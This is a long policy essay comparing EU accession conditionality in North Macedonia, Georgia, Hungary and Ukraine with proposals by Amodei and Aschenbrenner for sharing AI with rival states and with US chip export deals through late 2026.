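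Greece dropped its veto, but in October 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France blocked the talks with North Macedonia, arguing that the EU should first reform the way it admitted new members. The EU changed its procedure and approved the talks in March 2020. That November, Bulgaria blocked their start because it wanted concessions from North Macedonia over the two countries' history and language. Under a compromise that France arranged in 2022, North Macedonia must add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution before it can open any negotiating chapters. In the 2021 census, about 3,500 of its residents described themselves as Bulgarian.

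None of the three vetoes had much to do with how North Macedonia's government treated its people. The EU had one set of published criteria, but every member could add its own demands, and satisfying Greece did nothing to restrain Bulgaria. Pauly describes the same difficulty when threats come from several opponents at once. Zaev's party lost the 2024 election heavily to a party that had opposed the name agreement. Before he changes the constitution, the new prime minister, Hristijan Mickoski, wants a guarantee that Bulgaria will make no further demands. The Brussels Times reports that the country had still not adopted the amendments by November 2026. The EU had handled Albania's application together with North Macedonia's, but Albania went ahead without it in 2024 and has since opened all its negotiating chapters.

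Zaev's concession did bring one large reward. Greece had also been blocking North Macedonia's entry into NATO, and the country was able to join in March 2020. The bargain with Greece largely held, but the promise that depended on the other EU members failed.

### Why Georgia's rulers turned away

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, refused the EU's terms while the offer was improving. The EU made Georgia a candidate in December 2023 and set out nine steps, including holding free and fair elections in 2024, making the courts independent and reducing the influence of oligarchs. The party's founder, Bidzina Ivanishvili, is the country's richest man and is widely thought to direct its government from behind the scenes, so he had much to lose from that last step.

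In March 2023, while Georgia was waiting for candidate status, the party had introduced a bill requiring groups with foreign funding to register as agents of foreign influence. The EU objected, crowds surrounded parliament, and the party withdrew the bill within days. It brought back almost the same bill in April 2024, four months after the EU granted the status, and passed it despite larger protests and clear warnings from Brussels. The timing suggests that the party had restrained itself until it received the reward. But an election was due that October, which gave it a separate reason to weaken the civic groups that would monitor the vote.

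Georgian Dream claimed victory in that election, and the opposition rejected the result. On 28 November 2024 Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that his government would not seek accession talks before the end of 2028 and would refuse EU budget grants until then. He accused European politicians of blackmail and said Georgia would still be ready to join by 2030. His party also argued that the West wanted to draw Georgia into Russia's war with Ukraine.

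No record of the private discussions of Georgia's ruling party comparable to the Politburo minutes has been published, so we have to infer its motives from its actions. Fear of Russia could explain a cautious foreign policy, but not why the party would jail its domestic rivals. *EU Says Georgia's Accession Process Remains 'De Facto Halted' Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2026), in the Tbilisi newspaper The Messenger, quotes the Commission's finding that most opposition leaders are "either facing criminal charges, in exile or imprisoned". The authorities were also asking the Constitutional Court to ban the main opposition parties. A government that feels it has to go this far to stay in office could not have held the election the EU was asking for without risking defeat.

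Refusal has done Georgia's government little harm so far. The economy was growing by 7.5%, according to the Commission's 2026 report. The EU has suspended visa-free travel for holders of diplomatic and service passports and could extend the suspension to all Georgians, but most of the people it would then punish want to join the EU. EU foreign ministers plan to discuss Georgia again in January 2027. The offer is still open to a future government, as it was in Slovakia, but Georgians have far less chance than Slovaks had of electing one that would accept it.

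### Hungary inside the EU

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution by itself. It rewrote the electoral law in its own favour and lowered the retirement age for judges, which emptied many senior posts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the early retirements in 2012, but by then the government had filled most of the posts.

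In 2018 the European Parliament began the Article 7 procedure for suspending Hungary's voting rights. Suspension requires all the other members to agree, and Hungary and Poland, which had faced the same procedure since 2017, had promised to protect each other. Hungary continued to receive EU money, which totalled €27.2 billion between 2014 and 2020, or about 3.2% of its national income a year, according to an academic's opinion article for RTÉ, *Why EU funding was the decisive factor in Hungary's election*.

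In 2018 the Commission proposed letting the EU cut a member's funds for breaches of the rule of law. Hungary and Poland resisted, and in late 2020 they held up the EU's seven-year budget and its pandemic recovery fund. Germany brokered a compromise. Under the regulation that followed, the EU can act only if a breach affects or seriously threatens its own budget in a sufficiently direct way. This covers corrupt public contracts but usually not political control of television. EU leaders also agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court had ruled on it. The Court upheld it in February 2022, and the Commission opened a case against Hungary that April, days after Orbán won his fourth election in a row.

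The 2020 regulation accounted for less than a fifth of the money the EU eventually withheld. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Raising the cost of rule of law breaches* (2026) sets out how that regulation and two other funding rules worked. Most of the money in the table is "cohesion" funding, which the EU gives to its poorer regions.

| Rule | How it works | Frozen for Hungary from 2022 | What happened to the money |
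|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-of-law regulation | Money flows unless member governments vote by a large majority to stop it | €6.3 billion | €4.2 billion released in October 2026; the rest expired |
| Fundamental rights condition on cohesion funds | The Commission alone can refuse to reimburse spending | €21.9 billion, including the €6.3 billion above | €10.2 billion released in December 2023 |
| Recovery fund | No money flows until the country meets agreed targets | €10.4 billion | Commission provisionally approved most of a request for up to €10 billion in November 2026 |

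Whether funds were paid or withheld by default made a large difference. Under the regulation, the Commission had to persuade other governments to punish a fellow member, and those governments reduced the proposed cut from 65% of three funding programmes to 55% after Hungary had made what the Centre calls "a few superficial legal changes". With the recovery fund, Hungary had to show that it had met the conditions before it received anything.

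Orbán made limited changes to recover the money. His government set up an Integrity Authority to look for misuse of EU funds, and in 2023 it gave a council of judges more power over the courts. Further steps would have been riskier for him, because independent prosecutors could have investigated allies who had grown rich on public contracts. He also borrowed from China, which reduced his dependence on Brussels but carried more financial risk, according to RTÉ.

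On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reform was good enough to unlock €10.2 billion. EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open accession talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto. He left the room and let the other 26 agree. In *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins*, Freund (2025) asks whether the Commission had bought his consent. Daniel Freund is a Green member of the European Parliament who helped start its lawsuit over the payment. The evidence for a trade is mostly the timing, but a member government does have leverage that a candidate lacks, because the EU needs its vote.

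The legal objection to the payment is stronger. In February 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended annulling the decision (*Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026). She argued that the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and working, and that it must show how the country has met each condition. eucrim's *Spotlight AG* notes that the Commission never published its decision. The Court had not ruled by late April 2026.

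*Hungary after Orbán?* (Maurice, 2026), a European Policy Centre paper, reports that around €18 billion in EU funds for Hungary was still blocked just before the election of April 2026. Cohesion funds expire if a country does not use them in time, and Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024 and another €1 billion a year later. It was also paying a fine of €1 million a day for disobeying a court ruling on asylum. These losses made the EU's threat to withhold money more believable than any statement from Brussels did, because they grew without anyone having to take a new decision.

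### Whether the frozen money decided the election

Hungarians voted Orbán out on 12 April 2026. With 98.9% of the vote counted, Tisza, led by former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, had 54% and Fidesz had 37%, according to European Movement Ireland. Turnout was a record 77.8%. The electoral system that Fidesz had designed to reward the largest party gave Tisza 138 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution.

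The case for a large effect starts with the economy. According to the RTÉ article, growth stalled after 2022, just as the EU began to withhold funds, and was only 0.4% in 2025. Magyar promised to get the money released, a promise the Jacques Delors Centre calls "a key ingredient" of his campaign.

But other shocks hit Hungary at the same time. Energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and inflation passed 25% in early 2023. The government could also keep spending money from the EU's previous budget until the end of 2023, so the freeze took effect gradually and cannot explain much of the first slump. It probably did more harm in 2024 and 2025, when public investment was weak, but nobody has yet measured how much.

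Voters' stated reasons also suggest a smaller role. At a seminar reported in *Hungary vote driven by domestic anger but opens door to EU reset* (Nuttall, 2026), the pollster and analyst Paweł Zerka said that few people voted on foreign policy or European issues. A third of Magyar's supporters cited corruption and bad government, and others cited living costs or failing public services. Zerka added that these complaints overlap with the dispute over EU funds, since many people wanted a less corrupt country that could benefit from the money. Corruption was also the main reason the EU had given for using the regulation, so voters could share its concern without having the EU in mind.

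TOL's *With days to go before a crucial election* describes a 2023 survey of 2,000 Hungarians by the researcher Soso Makaradze and his colleagues. Government supporters tended to blame the EU for the freeze, while opposition supporters mostly blamed the government. The 41% who supported neither side were not split in this way, so a campaign could most easily persuade them. The article also quotes the political scientist Kinga Koranyi, who thought most Hungarians did not understand the issue or care much about it.

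Openly welcoming the freeze was politically risky for the opposition. In April 2025 Kinga Kollár, a Tisza member of the European Parliament, said that withholding the funds had lowered living standards and would improve her party's chances. A poll reported by Hungary Today (2025) found that 64% of adults opposed politicians who supported the suspension for party reasons. The pollster, the Nézőpont Institute, is close to Fidesz and worded its question to favor the party. But Magyar drew a similar conclusion, and talked about recovering the money rather than about why Hungary deserved to lose it.

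The freeze most likely contributed to Orbán's defeat by weakening an already weak economy and giving his opponent something concrete to promise. It is much less likely to have decided the election, which Tisza won by 17 points. The freeze also hurt people the EU did not want to punish. The regulation requires a government to keep paying the final recipients of suspended funds, but CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, found that this requirement had been largely ineffective in Hungary. Budapest's opposition mayor complained that cities and civic groups were among the first to suffer.

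### What happened to the money afterwards

Magyar's government took office in May and had to meet Hungary's targets by the recovery fund's deadline of 31 August. The fund closes at the end of 2026. In April, Maurice thought it highly unlikely that Hungary would get the whole sum. The government changed more than 100 laws and strengthened the Integrity Authority. It also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join.

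On 23 September the Commission proposed lifting the measures it had imposed under the regulation, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). Member governments agreed within three weeks. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that Hungarian universities run by public trusts can also rejoin EU exchange and research programmes, perhaps from spring 2027.

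The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026) reports that in November the Commission found Hungary had met 126 of the 127 targets for its recovery money and only partly met the other, a report on tax rules. The Commission expects to pay most of the money by 31 December, according to *Közel tízmilliárd eurónyi uniós forrást hagyott jóvá az Európai Bizottság Magyarországnak* (2026), from Vajdaság MA, a Hungarian-language outlet in Serbia. Hungary's plan had 368 targets in April, so the shorter list must be part of why this went so quickly.

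As in Slovakia after 1998, the same conditions led to far more reform under a government that wanted to meet them. Magyar had campaigned against corruption, and the laws the EU wanted mostly threatened his predecessors. The money better explains how quickly his government legislated than why it chose these reforms.

Poland shows the risk of paying too early. The EU had frozen about €137 billion in funds for Poland, and it released the money in early 2024, within months of the election that brought Donald Tusk to power, largely because of his plan to restore the courts. By April 2026 he had still not carried out the whole plan, because he lacked the votes to change the constitution and two successive presidents had obstructed him. About a third of serving judges still owed their posts to a council that the EU's Court considers unlawfully constituted.

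Maurice argues that the EU gave up its leverage too soon and should have paid in stages. His argument is weaker for Poland, because the people blocking reform were Tusk's opponents. Withholding the money would have punished his government for their vetoes and might have helped them return to power. Staged payment makes more sense in Hungary, where the government has the votes to act. Freund (2026), in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, reports that three members of the European Parliament who visited Budapest that autumn found that the new laws largely met the conditions, but that it was too early to know whether they would work in practice. Once the EU has paid the recovery money, it will have less to withhold if the laws do not work.

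For the EU's next budget, from 2028 to 2034, the Commission has proposed dropping the requirement that a breach of the rule of law must directly affect EU money. It has also proposed paying out much more of the budget on the recovery fund's terms. Member governments would still have to vote to suspend funds over the rule of law. The Jacques Delors Centre doubts that they would suspend funds to a country as large as France, and proposes that suspensions should take effect unless a large majority votes against them.

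### Nine days in Ukraine

On 22 July 2025 Ukraine's parliament voted to put two anti-corruption bodies, an investigative bureau and a specialised prosecutor's office, under the control of the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates. Ukraine had created both bodies after its 2014 revolution, partly because the EU and the International Monetary Fund had made them a condition of visa-free travel and loans. They had recently begun investigating people close to President Volodymyr Zelensky, who signed the law the evening it passed.

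| Date | In Ukraine | In Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Parliament passes the law; protests begin in Kyiv and other cities | The enlargement commissioner calls it a serious step back |
| 23 July | Larger protests; Zelensky promises a new bill | The Commission's president asks him for an explanation |
| 24 July | Zelensky submits a bill restoring the bodies' independence | |
| 25 July | Protests continue | The EU says it will hold back €1.5 billion of a €4.5 billion payment |
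| 31 July | Parliament passes the bill without a vote against, and he signs it | The Commission welcomes the vote |

The protests were the largest since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and took place although martial law banned mass gatherings. Zelensky defended the law on the first night and changed course the next day. Protesters and European officials had both begun to object within hours of the vote and wanted the same thing, so the order of events does not show which of them persuaded him.

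The €1.5 billion reduction is easier to rule out as the cause of his decision, because the EU announced it a day after he had submitted the new bill, and it concerned reforms that Ukraine had already failed to complete on time. It may have helped to hold the votes together in parliament until 31 July. The general threat to European aid may have influenced him, because Ukraine could not pay for its pensions, schools and hospitals during the war without foreign money, much of it from the EU.

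Georgia is a rough comparison. Its government also faced mass protests and European warnings over a single law in 2024, but went ahead with it. Protest backed by the EU is therefore not enough when a ruler can manage without the EU's money and is willing to use the police. Zelensky could not easily do either, because he needed both European aid and the support of the protesters, many of whom had relatives at the front. The comparison cannot show whether European warnings would have worked in Kyiv without the protests. Zelensky's first response suggests that he had expected the law to stand, and European officials had known about the bill for too short a time to organise a stronger threat. The protests were probably the more urgent pressure, while Ukraine's dependence on the EU made it much harder for him to wait for them to fade.

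Restoring the two bodies was politically risky for him. In November 2025 they accused his former business partner of organising about $100 million in kickbacks at the state nuclear company, and two ministers lost their posts. His chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home. A year later the Commission found that the bodies were still working "overall independently and effectively", according to The Brussels Times.

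### Membership in stages

The EU has been dividing its reward into smaller parts. After the French veto of 2019, it grouped the negotiating chapters into six clusters and gave itself clearer powers to halt or reverse talks with a country that went backwards. Since 2024 it has also paid the Western Balkans and Ukraine in instalments as they complete agreed reforms. In June 2026 the Commission was preparing to offer candidates staged access to EU funds and the single market without promising fast membership, according to a summary of a *Politico* report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

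In October the Commission made non-binding proposals for changing the EU before it grows, described in The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026). They included gradual integration, new safeguards and the use of "passerelle" clauses, which let member governments switch some decisions from unanimity to majority voting if they all agree. The New Union Post's *The EU's idea behind the new model of gradual integration* (2026) reports that on 4 November the Commission proposed a common approach to bringing candidates into EU programmes and agencies before they join. The Commission also drew up one-year roadmaps for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, which member governments still have to consider.

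As with the staged relief for Poland, smaller steps reduce the candidate's risk. The EU can also withdraw access to a programme more easily than it can suspend a full member's rights. But early benefits may make admitting new members seem less urgent to existing ones. Turkey has had its customs union for thirty years and is no closer to joining. Staging also leaves the national vetoes in place, so it would not by itself have helped Zaev.

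The EU increasingly ties enlargement, including its new gradual integration plan, to agreement with its foreign policy as well as to democratic reform, according to Euronews' *EU alignment test puts Serbia, Georgia and Turkey in a bind* (2026). This could make the terms less clear, because a government that improves its courts may still score badly on its relations with Russia.

Montenegro will probably be the first country to test the new safeguards. By November it had provisionally closed 21 of its 33 negotiating chapters, and it could close the rest by the end of 2026 if member governments agreed. It would be the first new member since Croatia in 2013. According to The New Union Post, member governments have begun discussing clauses for Montenegro's accession treaty that would let them respond if it reversed its reforms after joining. The safeguards in Hungary's 2003 accession treaty expired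 three years after it joined, before Orbán returned to power.

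## What has been proposed for AI, and the terms on which it is exported

The best-known proposals for offering AI to rival governments are each a few paragraphs in a long essay about AI in general, whereas the EU divided its demands on Montenegro into 33 negotiating chapters. The proposals also differ on what the rivals should do in return. The United States has been exporting AI on terms that have little in common with any of them.

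### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his plan, a group of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The group would use its lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries as the carrot.

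Most countries would receive these benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Amodei does not say whether they would also have to become more democratic. As described, a monarchy or military government could support the strategy without reforming at home. The coalition's worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they preferred to "give up competing with democracies" and receive the benefits rather than face a stronger enemy.

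The demand on rivals therefore concerns power between states and includes nothing about elections or courts. Amodei expects political change inside autocracies to come in other ways. He writes that American policymakers once believed free trade would liberalize China, and that this "very much didn't happen". He also sees no strong reason to think that AI by itself favours democracy. But he hopes that better health and education would weaken support for authoritarian leaders, and that democracies could use AI to open channels of information that autocrats cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A rival that accepted this bargain would have stopped competing without any promise that the coalition would not interfere in its politics.

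Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Under his plan, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules and defend one another against hostile uses of AI. They would also spread AI's economic benefits, for example by aligning their procedures for approving medicines so that AI-designed drugs reached patients sooner.

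This time he sets a condition on how members govern. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States. These would subject autonomous weapons to oversight by courts and legislatures, and ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. They would also stop governments from bypassing privacy law by buying personal data in bulk, and give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state a right to AI at least as capable as the state's own.

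These safeguards are institutional reforms, which go well beyond a policy concession such as issuing exit visas. A judge who can switch off the government's drones can overrule the ruler on the matter that might count most in a crisis. Yet Amodei does not list competitive elections among the standards, and he writes that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries "less naturally aligned" with the democracies could join if they met the standards.

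He does not say who would judge whether a country met them, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them. The EU needed yearly reports and a civil service to judge whether countries met its conditions, and Hungary's case showed how poorly it dealt with a member that stopped meeting them. A condition against repression is also harder to check than one against a diploma tax, because a police force can use the same software to find a kidnapper or a dissident.

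Amodei has a commercial interest in these proposals. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round and had filed for a public share offering (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Withholding chips from China would slow some of Anthropic's competitors, and a coalition that spread AI among its members would enlarge the company's market. That does not make his argument wrong, and in the same essay he calls for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic takes a similar position as a company, arguing that elected governments should set the rules because autocrats have always depended on human enforcers and powerful AI may free them from this. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the whole strategy as "fundamentally flawed", even from the standpoint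 of American security.

### The opposite demand

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a different kind of offer in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI research to lead to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human, and thinks a lead of a year or two would bring overwhelming military power. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, it should offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and other adversaries and guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of the technology and follow common safety rules.

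His argument depends on timing. He calls an earlier treaty "fanciful" because a lead of a few months might decide the balance of power, and each government would be tempted to cheat in secret or would fear that the other was cheating. If the democracies were two years ahead, their rivals would know they could not catch up. The United States would still have reason to offer them something, because a desperate government might attack or try to sabotage the American effort.

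Aschenbrenner's offer includes a guarantee that Amodei's first essay lacks. A ruler who gave up the race would lose military standing, but the winner would promise to let him go on ruling, so he would have less to lose by accepting. The offer has no conditions that would benefit the people he rules. A Chinese leader could meet Aschenbrenner's terms and still track dissidents with AI, which would exclude him under Amodei's 2026 terms.

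Aschenbrenner does not defend this result on moral grounds. Elsewhere in the series he warns that a dictator with superintelligence could police his country with obedient robots and near-perfect lie detectors, and that a revolt or coup might never remove him. He evidently considers war and uncontrolled AI more urgent dangers. But he does not explain how the United States could share the peaceful benefits without strengthening such a dictator's police.

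### What the nuclear bargain asked for

Both men invoke the history of nuclear technology. Amodei calls his plan "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower launched in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow more cooperation with other countries. In the following years, the United States signed agreements with dozens of governments and supplied many of them with research reactors, fuel and training. The recipients promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes and accepted checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections, began work in 1957.

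Aschenbrenner refers to the wider arrangement that followed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the members to help one another with it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Aschenbrenner adds that American military power ultimately backed the system.

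Neither bargain required a government to liberalize. The United States supplied research reactors to Franco's Spain, the Shah's Iran and apartheid South Africa. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the 1968 treaty, and its allies in Eastern Europe signed it as one-party states. Before a country can receive major nuclear exports from the United States, American law still requires it to accept inspections, physically protect the material and get American consent before reprocessing fuel or passing it on. These conditions do not cover the country's courts, press or elections.

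The precedent therefore supports offering benefits in return for restraint in weapons, which is Aschenbrenner's bargain and roughly what Amodei asks of rivals in his first essay. It is not evidence that a government would accept limits on how it controls its own people in return for technology, which is what the 2026 essay proposes.

Nuclear assistance also outlasted some of the promises attached to it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. In Iran, the government that took power in 1979 kept the reactor that the United States had supplied under the Shah.

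### Three things to share

"AI's benefits" could mean a cheaper medicine or a hundred thousand chips. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources used to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the money that AI earns.

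The resources that could be shared include chips, cloud computing, data, trained staff and knowledge of how to train a model. Governments could pool computing power, much as European states share the particle accelerators at CERN. Sharing access means letting people abroad use a system that stays under its owner's control, perhaps at lower prices in poorer countries. To share the money, rich governments could increase their aid, companies could give away profits above a set level, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

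In a bargain between rivals, what matters is how much each option strengthens the recipient. Benefit sharing gives other countries AI's products, income or monitored access without much changing the balance of power. Power sharing gives them resources or control rights that make them much stronger relative to the giver. Money usually counts as benefit sharing, although a government can spend it on weapons, as American officials feared when they considered aid to Gorbachev. Large numbers of chips usually count as power sharing, because a government that has them can train and run its own models for any purpose.

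Foreign access to an AI system can be harmless or a security risk, depending on what the system can do. A foreign hospital that uses AI to read scans poses no threat, but a foreign intelligence service might use the same company's best model to find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. A model that looks harmless today may also turn out to have military uses when its owner improves it.

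Aschenbrenner offers rivals only a share of AI's benefits, since he limits his promise to peaceful uses. Amodei's 2026 coalition would share sources of power among its members, including chips, chipmaking equipment and AI for defence. Amodei asks more of a government than Aschenbrenner does, but also offers it much more.

The options also differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A company can close an account in minutes, and a government can stop payments at the end of the month. Chips, like reactors, stay with the buyer. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight AI model, whose published parameters let anyone with suitable computers run it.

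Clare and colleagues point out that some forms of sharing could make recipients dependent on a foreign supplier, which could then use its position to influence them. A country that wants to build its own AI industry will see this as a danger, though it may be what a leading state wants from the policy. They mention conditional access as one motive for sharing, but their condition is joining common standards for AI safety and governance, which need not threaten a ruler's position. They also describe a motive for sharing without conditions. If countries expect to benefit whoever wins the AI race, they have less reason to fear losing and may take fewer risks to avoid it.

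They raise one objection that applies to all conditional offers, which is that markets may spread the benefits anyway. Users in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models was falling quickly. This raises q in the earlier formula, the chance that a ruler gets the reward without complying.

### Quotas by country

American governments have so far asked for much less than either Amodei or Aschenbrenner proposes. The table lists the main export measures of 2025 and 2026 and the conditions officials published. None required a foreign government to change how it treated its own people.

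| Measure | What it allowed or restricted | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chip quotas for most countries | Security standards, with a larger quota for governments that aligned their export controls with Washington's |
| Chip sales to China, 2025–26 | Nvidia's H20 chip, then the more powerful H200 | Approved buyers, testing and a share of the revenue |
| Exports programme, from April 2026 | Government backing for packages of American AI | No Chinese suppliers |
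| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | All foreign access to two models | A licence for every foreign user |
| New status for the United Arab Emirates, July 2026 | Chips without a licence | Buyer must be the government or an approved company |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese firms; chips for five further countries | Checks on customers and owners |
| Agreement with Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Physical and remote security, checks on customers |

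The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last week in office, dividing countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Most other countries faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time over three years, unless particular companies won special authorisation. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

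Biden's officials sorted countries by how far they trusted each one to keep chips away from China. All eighteen close partners were democracies, but so were Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, which the rule put in the middle group with Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Freer elections would not have moved any country up, though better customs checks and guarded data centres might have.

President Donald Trump's administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, but did not complete the formal repeal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that nobody ever enforced the rule. The document uses "SI" for AI because an executive order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

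The same document added a restriction aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to a company based in China or another embargoed country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as much closer scrutiny of third-party data centres. The rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

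Exporters also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if they report their activities. The bureau warns that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export system, a form of conditionality aimed at smuggling rather than political reform.

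### Chips for the Gulf

Washington removed licence requirements for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in July 2026, four months before it imposed the new ones on Brazil and Indonesia. Brazilians and Indonesians elect their presidents, while the UAE bans political parties and its hereditary rulers choose the president. The Emirati government and approved companies, including the AI firm G42, can now buy advanced chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE became the first Arab country in the group that Washington trusts most with sensitive technology.

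According to Freifeld, the Commerce Department justified giving the UAE this status by citing decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and trade and investment. The Emirates had also met an earlier demand about foreign alignment when G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. That was a costly commercial choice, but it did not make the country's rulers more vulnerable to any domestic opponent.

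Qatar's agreement followed on 23 November 2026. The United States promised to approve exports of up to 100,000 advanced chips for QAI, the country's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The total is about six times the diffusion rule's standard limit for countries in Qatar's group, although the chips are of a later generation. Two-thirds of them are reserved for the American operators, which decide who uses the machines, so much of the deal is closer to benefit sharing than the total suggests.

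The U.S. Department of Commerce compares the security requirements to those in its other Gulf agreements and says that officials will monitor compliance continuously. The announcement contains no demand about Qatar's politics. Two years earlier, Qatar's government had held a referendum that ended elections to the country's advisory council, which voters had chosen for the first time in 2021. Under a policy like the EU's, negotiators would at least have raised that step backwards.

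There is a strategic case for leaving political reform out of the export terms. Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, and the Gulf states have money and energy for data centres that they might otherwise fill with Chinese equipment. Demanding elections would probably have ended the talks with them. Washington gave Ceaușescu's Romania tariff preferences for much the same reason, because it valued his foreign policy.

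### Chips for China

The United States has also allowed chip sales to China, the rival that Amodei and Aschenbrenner have in mind. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

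In December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Rules issued the following month required independent testing of the chips in the United States and limited sales to China to half the volume bought by American customers. In November 2026 Chinese companies still needed a licence for advanced chips.

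In these exchanges the United States demanded magnets, money and safeguards against military use, but not the release of prisoners or any change in censorship. In 1978 Carter had refused to let the Soviet news agency buy a computer because of two trials of dissidents, and that computer was worth far less to the Soviet Union than advanced AI chips are to China. The Chinese government was slow to accept even these terms. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

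Human rights have influenced one part of American export policy. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales to 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, because of their role in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Like the Magnitsky penalties, these restrictions targeted particular offenders, in this case firms and police bureaus that wanted American parts. The department did not offer Beijing anything in return for closing the detention camps in Xinjiang.

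### A menu for foreign buyers

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, including chips, data, models, security and applications. The department's International Trade Administration says the resulting American AI Exports Program aims to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology.

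The department invited groups of companies to propose packages between April and June 2026 and received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it chose the first 33 groups. American diplomats will present their packages to foreign governments as a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). When a foreign buyer chooses a package, its sellers get faster decisions on export licences, help from American officials in dealing with the buyer's government, and priority for federal finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals that do not cover the whole range of technology.

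The strictest political condition in the American AI Exports Program applies to sellers. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Simpson Thacher. Officials describe buyers only as "trusted partners". When the International Trade Administration opened the programme, one of its leaders said that the world's AI should rest on American "technology, standards, and values", but the published terms do not require buyers to adopt particular values. A State Department scheme from August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related goods is also for allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

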